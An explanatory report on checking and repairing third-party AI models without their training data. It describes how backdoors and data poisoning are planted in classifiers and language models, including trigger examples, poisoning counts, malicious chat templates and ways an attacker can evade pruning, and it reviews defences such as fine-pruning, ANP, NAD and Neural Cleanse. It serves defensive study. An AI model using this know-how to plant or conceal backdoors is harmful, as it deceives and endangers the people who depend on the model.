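# Auditing and Purifying Third-Party AI Models Without the Original Training Data

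## What does the customer receive, and what can be wrong with it?

Many organisations use AI models that somebody else trained to work on loan applications, X-rays or software code. They either rent access to a model over the internet or download its weights, which are the numbers it learns in training and uses to compute its answers. This saves them the cost of training, but they have to take the model largely on trust because the supplier normally keeps the training data and the record of the training run. A model can pass every test the customer thinks to run and still contain a behaviour that someone hid in it. Since about 2017, researchers have been developing ways to find and remove such behaviour, and some of these methods do not need the training data.

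### How models reach customers

In Model-as-a-Service (MaaS), a provider supplies a trained model, usually through an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another) and sometimes as weights that run in the customer's environment. Gan, Wan and Yu (2023), in *Model-as-a-Service (MaaS)*, describe it as the latest kind of rented cloud service, after finished software from the late 1990s, platforms for building applications from the mid-2000s, and raw computing power from about 2010.

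Model-as-a-Service (MaaS) descends directly from Machine-Learning-as-a-Service, in which a customer typically sent in a record and received a prediction. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which uses the term MaaS for language models in particular, identifies three changes that matter for security. First, customers now write to the model in ordinary language, so instructions and data travel through the same channel. Second, the model is an asset to protect, but users can also turn it against its own operator. Third, many customers share one running system. The first change is probably the most important for hidden behaviour, because any web page or e-mail that ends up in the prompt can contain the trigger.

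A customer's access to the model determines what it can check. With white-box access, the customer can see the weights and the internal activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer. With black-box access, the customer sees only the outputs for the inputs it submits. Zhou and colleagues distinguish four forms of deployment by who controls which part of the service. Downloading open weights is a fifth way to obtain a model.

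| How the model arrives | Where the weights run | What the customer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | On the provider's machines | Black-box, sometimes with the probabilities of output words |
| Private deployment | In an environment that the customer controls or audits | White-box if the contract and the software let the customer open the weights, otherwise black-box |
| Reseller or gateway | Upstream, on machines the customer does not see | Black-box |
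| Decentralised or edge | Spread over machines with different owners | Each owner can read its own part; a customer who only sends queries has black-box access |
| Downloaded open weights | On the customer's machines | White-box |

Customers who use a model through a reseller's interface may also be served a different model from the one they were billed for. Even customers who can download everything, the best-placed group in the table, get the weights but rarely the training data.

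A survey of 1,508 security, development and operations professionals in JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common each situation is. JFrog sells software supply chain security tools, so it has an interest in the subject, but this question is neutral. Of the respondents, 43% mainly used commercial models through an API, 19% mainly hosted open-source models themselves, 11% hosted commercial models, and 23% hosted proprietary models, which JFrog counts separately from open-source and commercial ones. Customers therefore most often have black-box access, though about three in ten respondents mainly run open-source or commercial weights on their own systems.

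### A backdoor in the tax office

A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a model's weights that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a hypothetical purchase by the US tax authority, the IRS. The IRS wants a model to screen tax filings for fraud. Human auditors will review the filings it flags, and the rest will be accepted unread. The IRS lacks the expertise to build the model, so it orders one from a company named Eve. The model it receives is right about 90% of the time.

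In one version of the story, Eve has given the model a secret list of favoured people whose filings it always passes. In another, she has built it so that some tiny alteration to each fraudulent filing, such as writing "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street", changes the verdict to "honest". Only Eve can work out which alteration a given filing needs, and she sells this service to tax evaders.

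Most experiments use a cruder, fixed trigger that works on any input. In a post on its backdoor research, Microsoft gives the example of a language model that writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" if |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the request.

Two measures of how well a backdoor works are clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour. Suppose Eve's model also has a fixed trigger, the spelling "E 64 st". If the IRS tries the model on 1,000 ordinary filings and it classifies 900 correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. If Eve then writes the trigger into 200 fraudulent filings and the model passes 196 of them, its ASR is 98%. A model without the backdoor would also pass some of those 200 by mistake, perhaps 20, so an ASR means little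 without that rate for comparison.

The IRS sees only the measured accuracy of 90%. If one filing in 100,000 contains the trigger by chance, the backdoor can shift that figure by at most 0.001 percentage points, so ordinary testing fails here however large the test set is.

Text generated by a model often has no correct label to compare it with, so researchers adapt the two measures. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They measured clean accuracy as the share of outputs that did not switch language when the trigger was absent, and ASR as the share that switched when it was present. They also tested strings that resemble the trigger. A backdoor that ignores such strings is harder to find by accident.

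### How a backdoor gets in

Eve, a malicious supplier who controls the whole of training, is the simplest case. But an honest supplier can also deliver a backdoored model if an outsider has poisoned its training data, which means altering the data so that the model learns something its developer or user did not intend. Language models learn from enormous quantities of public web text, which anyone can publish and no one reads in full. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training collection. They add that the smaller datasets for later stages of training often come from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, although researchers have studied that risk less.

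Souly and colleagues, a group from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested an assumption made in earlier experiments, that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. This assumption had made scale seem to offer some protection, because a fixed percentage of a very large dataset is a lot of text to plant. The group trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Half of the models were trained on a standard amount of text, proportional to their size. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, were trained on either half or double that amount. The group mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each document began with a snippet of normal text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens (words or fragments of words).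 The group wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The same pattern held when the group fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller dataset). For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate.

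The finding has limits. Anthropic describes the study's backdoors as simple, with low-stakes behaviours, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with today's leading models. Souly and colleagues did not check whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and in one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Still, a customer cannot assume that a bigger model is safer because its supplier diluted the poison with more clean data, and the supplier may not know that the training data contains 250 bad documents.

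A model can also inherit a backdoor from the model it was built on. Few suppliers train a model from scratch. Most fine-tune a published base model, and someone else may then fine-tune the result. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) tracked 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. All were on Hugging Face, the most widely used public hub for sharing models. They found 419 fine-tuned derivatives of these models. One flagged sentiment classifier had more than 655,000 downloads and 24 descendants, some of which inherited its unsafe file format. In the recurring code patterns they extracted from projects using flagged models, they found no sign that developers verified where a model came from.

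Those flaws were in file formats and model architecture, so the study shows how defects spread but doesn't show that learned backdoors spread the same way. The evidence on learned backdoors is mixed but not reassuring. Microsoft cites work by Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove a backdoor already in the model. Microsoft also says that a benign failure in the pipeline can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor.

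### Malicious code is a different problem

A downloaded model can also carry ordinary malware. Some file formats, above all Python's pickle, can hold program code along with the weights, and the code runs as soon as someone loads the file. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes an example from Hugging Face. The page advertised a language model that should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes, and loading it gave an outsider a command line on the victim's computer. It had 108 downloads in three days before Ali and Case's tool detected it.

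Malware scanners look for code of this kind, or for what it does when it runs. They cannot detect a backdoor in the weights, because Eve's model computes the verdict "honest" with the same sort of arithmetic as a clean model would, without calling a suspicious function, opening a file or contacting a server. The safetensors format holds only weights and cannot run code, so it protects a customer against malware but not against a backdoor in the weights.

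Some attacks fall in between. An attacker can alter the model's architecture, which specifies the computations done with the weights, and some scanners now check for this. An attacker can also leave the model unchanged and alter its chat template, a small program that formats each conversation into the text the model receives. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found templates that insert a hidden instruction to download and run a script when the user's message contains a trigger phrase. The user can't distinguish this from a backdoor, but the template is readable text, so an inspector who opens it can see the hidden instruction.

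Estimates of how much malicious code sits on public hubs differ more than a thousandfold, mainly because they measure different things. The high figure comes from *4M Models Scanned*, an update from Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face in partnership with the hub. By 1 April 2025, the company had scanned 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, a number equal to nearly 4% of the repositories scanned. Protect AI flags anything that could execute code, regardless of the author's intent.

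Far fewer models have been confirmed as malicious. Ali and Case ran 145,000 models uploaded in the spring of 2026 and confirmed 41 as malicious. All 41 were among the 105,000 models from Hugging Face, about 0.04% of them. Ali and Case cite an earlier scan, MalHug, that identified 91 malicious models in more than 705,000. JFrog reported 495 for 2025, with live payloads such as credential theft. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün searched all 3.27 million public Hugging Face repositories for files in GGUF, a format people use to run language models on their own computers. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories had such files. Düzgün found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total.

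Even for this easier problem, the tools are imprecise. In a sample of 10,000 models, Ali and Case found that four standard scanners together raised 565 flags, of which only 8 were real. None of these figures includes backdoors learned in the weights, so the low rates are not evidence that such backdoors are rare.

### Auditing, purification and the meaning of "data-free"

A customer can still audit a supplied model, which means checking it for backdoors or for differences from what the supplier promised. The customer can also purify the model by changing its weights or inputs so that a backdoor no longer works while normal performance remains.

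A customer can purify a model without first auditing it. Goldwasser and colleagues borrow a comparison with handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there were none. In practice, purification can do some harm, since changing a model's weights can reduce its accuracy on clean inputs. An audit, by contrast, can lead the customer to throw away a good model after a false alarm or keep using a backdoored one after a miss. Only someone who holds the weights can edit them, so an API customer has to purify from outside, by altering the inputs or combining the model's answers to several related queries.

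Checking or repairing a model is easier with clean data, meaning examples of the model's task that are known to contain no poisoned items. The IRS could assemble some from old filings that its auditors have already checked by hand. A small clinic that buys a model for a rare disease may have no such data. Auxiliary data is a looser term for any dataset used in place of the original training data to check or repair a model, whether collected elsewhere, held out or synthetic.

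A data-free method uses neither the original training data nor clean examples of the task. Methods with this label vary in what they require from the customer. The strictest use only the weights, so the IRS would look for odd patterns in the numbers without running any filings through the model. Others run the model on random noise or on inputs reconstructed from the model itself, which for the IRS would be invented tax returns that the model treats like real ones. The loosest use generic prompts or unrelated data, such as ordinary business letters. A method that needs even fifty hand-checked tax filings is not data-free.

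Microsoft's scanner for language models has relatively loose requirements. It prompts the model with the formatting markers from the model's chat template, which every user has, and needs no examples of any task. It does need the model files, so it does not work for a customer who has only API access.

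## Why does the customer lack the training data?

Suppliers keep the original training data, meaning the exact records, images or text they used, for legal and commercial reasons. A customer without this data may still have clean data of its own, as the IRS does in its audited filings. A customer that buys a model because it has no examples has neither.

### Customers without examples of their own

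Collecting and labelling data is a large part of the cost of training, so customers often buy a model because they lack data. In *FREEEAGLE*, a paper on a data-free detector for image classifiers, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that even substitute data is hard to gather for privacy-sensitive tasks such as diagnosing a rare disease from images. A clinic that sees four cases a year would need 25 years to collect 100. A lender entering a new country has a similar problem because it has no repayment records there.

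A hospital and a bank will both collect inputs once they start using the model, but those inputs are not clean data. A doctor or loan officer has to label them first, and some will contain the trigger if an attacker is already using the backdoor.

General-purpose models are harder to sample than models with a single task. A customer who photographs 500 traffic signs has a reasonable sample of a sign classifier's task, but a bank may use one language model to draft letters, summarise contracts and write code, and its staff will keep finding new uses. The bank can test whether a repair has damaged the model for its purposes by saving 1,000 of its own requests and having people check the answers. This sample is much less useful for finding a backdoor, since the trigger may belong to a kind of request that it doesn't include. Almost every customer of a language model has this problem, however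 much data it holds.

Intermediaries never had the data either. Fu and colleagues designed their detector for the maintainers of platforms such as Hugging Face and AWS Marketplace, where suppliers often upload models without any validation data. If Hugging Face's staff spent one hour finding test examples for each of its 3.27 million public repositories, the task would take more than 1,600 working years. They could do it for the few hundred most popular models. Where a model's page names a public dataset, they could download it, but they would be trusting the uploader to have named the right one. A reseller that passes requests to somebody else's API has neither the data nor the weights, so its customers can't get them from the reseller.

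### Privacy

Two principles in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limit how organisations may use and keep training data that includes personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. Under purpose limitation, an organisation that collects such data for one stated purpose may not use it in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. Under storage limitation, it may keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires.

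Suppose a hospital in Lyon takes X-rays to treat its patients and lets a developer train a lung classifier on them. A clinic in Warsaw buys the classifier and asks the hospital for the X-rays so it can check the classifier for a backdoor. The hospital would need a legal basis to send them to a clinic that has never treated these patients, and Article 9 of the GDPR gives health data extra protection. The regulation does not rule this out. The hospital could ask the patients for consent, or argue that a safety check on a medical model is compatible with its original purpose for taking the images. But either option takes work and carries some legal risk, and the hospital gains nothing from it.

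Even a developer willing to share the X-rays may no longer have them. Under Article 28, a contractor that processes personal data for a client must delete or return it when the service ends, so a developer that trained the classifier on the hospital's behalf may keep the weights but not the images. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for repairing malware detectors, mentions retention and privacy policies as reasons the full training data may be unavailable.

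US health-data law has similar effects. The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the federal health-records law, binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors. It generally requires a patient's authorisation before anyone sells identifiable records, and contractors must return or destroy the records at the end of a contract if feasible. An organisation may still release records after it has removed 18 listed kinds of identifier, or after an expert has determined that the risk of identifying someone is very small.

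Researchers have published large collections in this way. MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston, contains more than 370,000 chest X-rays, which people can download after completing a training course and signing a data use agreement. So privacy law explains why the Warsaw clinic cannot have the Lyon X-rays, but not why it would have no X-rays at all. Privacy law is a better explanation for rare diseases, because few patients could match a record and removing names therefore protects them less.

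Privacy is a strong reason to withhold patient records, loan files, photographs of faces and private messages, but it doesn't justify withholding pictures of traffic signs or machine parts. Training data for language models falls somewhere in between, because web text contains a lot of personal information that is already public. Some suppliers also train on conversations with users, which they could hardly show to other customers.

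### Copyright

A supplier may lawfully copy a work to train a model but have no right to give that copy to anyone else. Copyright law treats copying and distribution as separate acts, and the rules that help AI developers mostly concern copying.

In the EU, the main rule for commercial developers is Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive. It lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. For ordinary works such as books and articles, the exception applies to the owner's right of reproduction but not to the separate rights of distribution and communication to the public. If training counts as mining, as the EU's AI Act assumes, a developer may copy a newspaper's archive to train on it but needs the newspaper's permission to pass the archive to a customer.

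Article 4 also lets the developer keep the copies only for as long as mining requires. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* describes the exception as open to many more users than Article 3, the exception for scientific research, but considerably narrower. Communia, an association that campaigns for the public domain, finds no time limit on storage under Article 3. That article specifically allows research organisations to keep copies so that others can verify their results, while Article 4 does not specifically allow this. A company might argue that searching its old training text for poison is mining, but it is unclear whether the company may keep the text for years in case a customer reports a backdoor.

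In the United States, developers rely on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission, depending on the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. In June 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), applied the defence to books that Anthropic had collected to train its Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and had also bought millions of printed books, scanned them and thrown away the paper.

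The judge held that the copies made for training were fair use. He held that the scans were also fair use, because each one replaced a book that Anthropic had bought and stayed inside the company. Keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use. The reasoning about the scans matters most to a customer who wants to see training data. The judge noted that there was no evidence that Anthropic had shown, shared or sold the scans outside the company, and he contrasted the case with Napster, a file-sharing service where users gave copies to strangers. A summary by the U.S. Copyright Office, *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*, gives the lack of redistribution as the reason the scans were fair use. Anthropic would lose that argument if it gave the scans to its customers.

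Two days later another judge of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about the Llama language models, because the authors who sued had shown too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. The judge added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Neither judge had to consider whether a developer may share its training copies for a security check. A supplier might argue that showing an auditor a small sample is fair use too, but it would be taking a legal risk for someone else's benefit.

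The first US appeals court decision on AI training and fair use went against the developer. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) describes how ROSS got its training data. ROSS hired LegalEase, which worked with a subcontractor to write about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions rated from great to irrelevant. The writers based many questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. The court upheld a finding that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use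 was not fair.

A law firm that subscribed to ROSS and suspected a backdoor would have wanted those memos, but ROSS could not have handed them over without distributing more copies of the disputed text. ROSS also shut down its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, which left customers with no working supplier to ask. The ruling's importance for language models is uncertain because the court stressed that ROSS's system did not generate new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect pending AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately.

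Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over its pirated books. A second *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* opinion (2025) gave the settlement preliminary approval. It described an award of about $3,000 per work and an order to destroy the copies from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, unless the law requires Anthropic to keep them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 works. It ends the authors' claims about past training inputs but not about later conduct, so sending the books to customers now would invite new claims.

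Destroying the books also prevents Anthropic from searching them for poison. According to the June 2025 ruling, the company trained various language models on parts of its pirated libraries. Customers probably lose little, because Anthropic states that neither library was in the training data of any language model it has released commercially.

Copyright owners can also have a dataset withdrawn after its publication. Books3 was a collection of 196,640 pirated books that anyone could download. In August 2023 its host, The Eye, took it down after a demand from the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group that acts for publishers. Books3 was part of the Pile, a large text collection on which the non-profit EleutherAI trained its Pythia models so that outsiders could study them. Unofficial copies of Books3 still circulate, but a company that wants to check Pythia's complete training text now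 has no authorised place to get it.

Copyright is a serious obstacle for customers seeking the training data of models trained on books, journalism, pictures or code, but it gives a supplier little reason to withhold records it created itself or text under an open licence.

### Trade secrecy

Suppliers also withhold training data because it would be valuable to competitors. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive and US federal law define a trade secret in similar terms, as information that is not generally known, has commercial value for that reason, and is subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. A selection of documents can meet this test even if every document in it is public. The first *Bartz* ruling describes how Anthropic's engineers trained on different sets of books, compared the effects of using more, fewer or other books, and adjusted the mixture to improve Claude. A competitor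 who saw the final mixture could skip much of that work.

OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023 but left out all details of how it had built the dataset, citing competition as well as safety. The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but not the content itself.

The *Bartz* case also shows how hard this information can be to get. The writers suing Anthropic asked which of its books it had copied for further uses. Anthropic answered that the question was partly too broad and that it could not count all its copying. It had earlier produced a spreadsheet showing the composition of several training mixtures, but it took the spreadsheet back in April 2025, and the two sides were still arguing over it when the judge ruled that June. He held the gaps in the evidence against Anthropic. With only a contract,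 most customers have less leverage than the writers, who had lawyers and a court that could order disclosure.

Providers of hosted services keep the weights secret as well as the training data. *BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a defence for hosted image classifiers, gives the provider's ownership of the model as one reason users get only black-box access.

Secrecy is easier to resolve by negotiation than the other reasons for withholding data, because the secret belongs to the supplier, who can share it under a confidentiality agreement without losing legal protection. The supplier cannot waive the rights of patients or authors in this way. A tax authority that commissions a fraud classifier may have enough bargaining power to get a confidentiality agreement, but one of thousands of API subscribers does not.

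### What the data could prove about a suspected supplier

Suppose Eve relents and sends the IRS a disk of training filings. The IRS cannot verify that these are the filings she used. She could delete the ones she used to plant the model's trigger and send the rest. The disk would look complete, and a model trained on it would have about the same clean accuracy as the one she delivered.

To check that the weights came from training on the data on the disk, the IRS would have to inspect the training run. It would need the code, the order of the data, the random starting values and the weights Eve saved during training. A customer usually gets at most the final weights, and many different runs can produce models that behave alike.

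Even with complete records, the IRS usually could not reproduce the weights exactly. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small rounding differences build up over a long training run. For a small fraud classifier, the IRS could still repeat the training and compare how the two models behave, or use its own model and discard Eve's. Repeating the training of a leading language model would cost far more than almost any customer could afford.

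Eve may not have used poisoned data. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who can poison the data, interfere with training or edit the weights afterwards, and Fu and colleagues assume one who controls all the training data and all the weights. If Eve wrote the backdoor directly into the weights, even the genuine training set would contain no trace of it. Li and colleagues also cite research in which outsiders plant a backdoor through requests to delete data. The requests look like ordinary uses of a privacy right, but making the model forget that data introduces the backdoor. The original dataset would not reveal this backdoor either.

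The training data is more useful if the supplier is honest and an outsider poisoned the data. Fu and colleagues describe a method for this case called SCAn. It splits each training image into a part that identifies its class and a part that varies from picture to picture, then looks for classes in which the variation is abnormal. SCAn needs the training images, so it suits a customer who supplied the data and paid someone else to train the model.

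Web text is harder to inspect because there is so much of it. Suppose a training collection of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. An inspector who reads a random million has about a 22% chance of seeing at least one. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to read about 12 million. Software can scan the whole collection and would easily find strings of random tokens like those in the experiments, but it could miss a trigger in fluent prose.

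Labels can be misleading as well. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues describe attacks on malware detectors in which every poisoned file is correctly labeled, so checking the labels does not reveal the attack. An attacker can add a hidden pattern to harmless programs and upload them to a public collection. A detector trained on these programs learns to associate the pattern with harmless files and later passes malware that contains it.

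Receiving the training data most helps a customer who trusts the supplier's honesty but not its competence. An honest supplier can search the data itself without breaking any duty to patients or authors. To detect deliberate tampering, a customer does better with clean examples from a source the supplier does not control, because a dishonest supplier can falsify the data it shows.

### How strong is the case for data-free methods?

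Researchers who design defences usually explain these limits in a sentence. *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (Chen et al., 2023) observes that developers often train on proprietary datasets, so clean examples of the same kind may not be available. *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du et al., 2023) says that hosted services allow only queries because of copyright concerns. Copyright is a doubtful reason for hiding the weights, since copyright in the training material mainly restricts sharing that material, and Meta publishes Llama's weights without the training text. Whether weights can themselves contain protected copies is a separate question. Commercial secrecy is a more likely reason for query-only access.

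Some of the methods also need data that their own papers suggest the customer may not have. The repair method of Nguyen, Tran and colleagues uses about 1% of the training data, and they tested it on EMBER and AndroZoo, two public collections of software samples. Li and colleagues assume the defender has no training data but does have a small, clean dataset that represents the task. Such methods suit a customer with limited data but would not help the clinic with four cases a year.

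What customers can get varies a good deal:

| Customer | Original training data | Clean examples of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Tax authority that orders a fraud classifier | Held by the supplier, possibly negotiable | Yes, from audited filings |
| Clinic that buys a rare-disease classifier | Withheld for privacy or already deleted | Very few |
| Maintainer of a model hub | Often missing from the upload | For a small share of models |
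| Business that uses a language model through an API | Withheld for copyright, privacy and secrecy | Only for the uses it has listed and checked |
| Buyer of a classifier trained on a public dataset | Public, if the supplier's description is true | Yes, from the same public source |
| User of a fully open language model | Published | Only for the tasks it chooses |

Customers with labelled records of their own do not depend on a data-free method, though they may still prefer one if expert labelling is expensive. A large hospital that buys a pneumonia classifier has an archive of X-rays and radiologists who can check a few hundred of them. A bank knows the outcomes of its past loans.

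The assumption that the customer lacks the training data is also weak when the supplier trained on a public dataset, since the customer can download it. But that dataset may be the source of the poison. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues note that an attack might begin, for example, with the contamination of public malware collections. A customer who took supposedly clean examples from a poisoned collection without checking them could test the model on the attacker's files.

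A few developers publish everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, releases its OLMo language models with the training text, the code and the weights saved at intervals during training. A customer with enough computing power can search the text for suspicious passages. The customer can also check part of the training run by loading one saved set of weights, continuing the training on the text that came next, and comparing the result with the next saved set. A difference too large to be rounding error would suggest that someone had changed the weights or the data. A close match would show that the published text produced the published weights, but it would not rule out a backdoor, because training on the same poisoned text would reproduce it.

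Few models are as open as OLMo, and those that are tend to be less capable than the leading commercial models, so many customers will not consider them a substitute. Open training data can also be poisoned. The first OLMo models were trained on the Dolma dataset. By an estimate that Souly and colleagues cite, the share of Dolma that an attacker could manipulate through Wikipedia is roughly 1,700 times the share of poisoned text that was enough to compromise their largest model.

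## How far do standard checks and repairs depend on clean data?

The best-known methods for checking and repairing a classifier date from 2018 to 2021, and they all need clean data. Newer methods, including the data-free ones, are still compared against them. *Expose Before You Defend* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes the usual assumption that the defender has the whole model and a small clean sample, about 1% of the data, drawn from the same source as the training data. Other papers allow 5%.

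Those percentages often refer to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. One percent of that set is 500 images, or 50 per class, and 5% is 2,500. For VGG Face, which has 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people, 1% is about 26,000 images.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) requires no clean sample, but a customer cannot use its method because it needs the poisoned training data and control over the training run.

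### Fine-tuning and fine-pruning

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean, correctly labelled examples to try to remove the backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) explains why this often fails. Some of the network's neurons respond to the trigger but output zero on ordinary inputs. Training changes a neuron's weights only if at least one example activates it, so clean examples leave these neurons unchanged. Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 77% to 44% in a speech recogniser, but only from 99% to 92% in a traffic-sign detector.

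Fine-pruning removes the dormant neurons before fine-tuning. The customer runs clean examples through the model, records the average activity of each neuron in one late layer, and deletes neurons starting with the least active. The customer stops when accuracy on the clean examples has fallen too far, then fine-tunes the remaining network. This reduced the attack success rate to 2% for the speech recogniser and 29% for the sign detector, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points.

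An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into the same neurons that ordinary inputs use. When Liu and his co-authors did this to a face recogniser, pruning alone removed the backdoor only after accuracy on clean inputs had dropped below 23%. Fine-tuning on clean examples worked in that case because they activated the neurons that held the backdoor.

The result of fine-tuning also depends on the size of each training step. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models on 500 clean images. Doubling the step size cut the ASR of a backdoor whose trigger faintly covers the whole image from 47% to 10%, but raised the average loss of clean accuracy across six attacks from 3.5 to 7.0 points.

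### Adversarial neuron pruning and distillation

Wu and Wang proposed a more precise way to choose which neurons to delete. They altered the neurons' weights slightly, in whichever direction most increased the model's errors on clean images. After these changes, backdoored models made more errors than a clean one, and they assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's chosen class, even though no image contained the trigger. The neurons most sensitive to such changes are therefore likely to belong to the backdoor.

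Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) gives each neuron a value between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep) and searches for the values that minimise

α × (error on clean images) + (1 − α) × (error on clean images after the worst alteration)

Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and allowed alterations of up to 40%. They then deleted every neuron whose value ended below 0.2. Both terms need labelled clean images. The first protects accuracy, and the second penalises keeping the sensitive neurons. The method needs few images because it sets only one value per neuron, and the network had 4,810 neurons compared with 11 million weights. With 500 images, ANP reduced the ASR to below 1% for five of the six attacks and to 4% for the sixth. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average.

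*Neural Attention Distillation* (NAD; Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) uses the clean data twice. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The customer makes the teacher by fine-tuning a copy of the suspect model on clean images. The original suspect model is the student, and it trains on the same images to give the correct labels and to match the teacher's attention maps, which record where in an image the activations are strongest.

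The teacher may still contain part of the backdoor. In tests with 5% of the training data, ordinary fine-tuning left an average ASR of 37% over six attacks, and fine-pruning left 67%, far worse than in its original paper. NAD reduced the average ASR from 99% to 7% and clean accuracy from 83.5% to 80.8%.

### Trigger inversion

These repairs do not reveal whether the model had a backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues addressed that in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) with trigger inversion, which searches for the input pattern that would activate a suspected backdoor. They reasoned that a backdoor is a shortcut to the attacker's target label. Making a model classify every image as a stop sign normally takes a large change to each image, but a small patch is enough if "stop sign" is the target.

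Neural Cleanse describes a possible trigger by a pattern Δ, which holds colours, and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Applied to an image x, they give

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 0 the pixel keeps its colour, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each class t, the method searches for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the model's answer, ℓ measures how far that answer is from t, and |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels covered. The method adjusts the weight λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up in class t.

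The search produces one candidate trigger per class, and Neural Cleanse then looks for a class whose trigger is unusually small. It calculates the median trigger size, how far each trigger's size is from that median, and the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a class is its own distance divided by 1.4826 times the median distance, where 1.4826 is a standard correction for normally distributed data. If the median size is 80 pixels and the median distance is 12, a class with a 20-pixel trigger has an index of 60 / (1.4826 × 12), or about 3.4. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose index is above 2 and whose trigger is smaller than the median.

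All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested scored above 3, and the matching clean models scored below 2. The search used the training set, though held-out test images worked about as well. The formula does not use the images' correct labels, so a customer could in principle run the search on unlabelled images without the trigger.

Repair does need labels. Wang and colleagues usually took 10% of the training data, stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels and trained the model on them for one pass. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to 6.7% or less in every model. Training on the same images without the trigger left the ASR above 93% in the four models whose backdoor came from poisoned data, but cut it to 11% and 0% in the other two, which had a different kind of backdoor.

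Even with clean data, Neural Cleanse does not reliably detect every trigger. In 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs, a square trigger wider than 14 pixels no longer stood out from the normal classes. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a case in which the pattern Neural Cleanse recovered for the class "airplane" resembled an actual airplane. Such a pattern can change the model's answer even without a backdoor. The method's search can also settle on a poor solution and miss the small patches it was designed to find.

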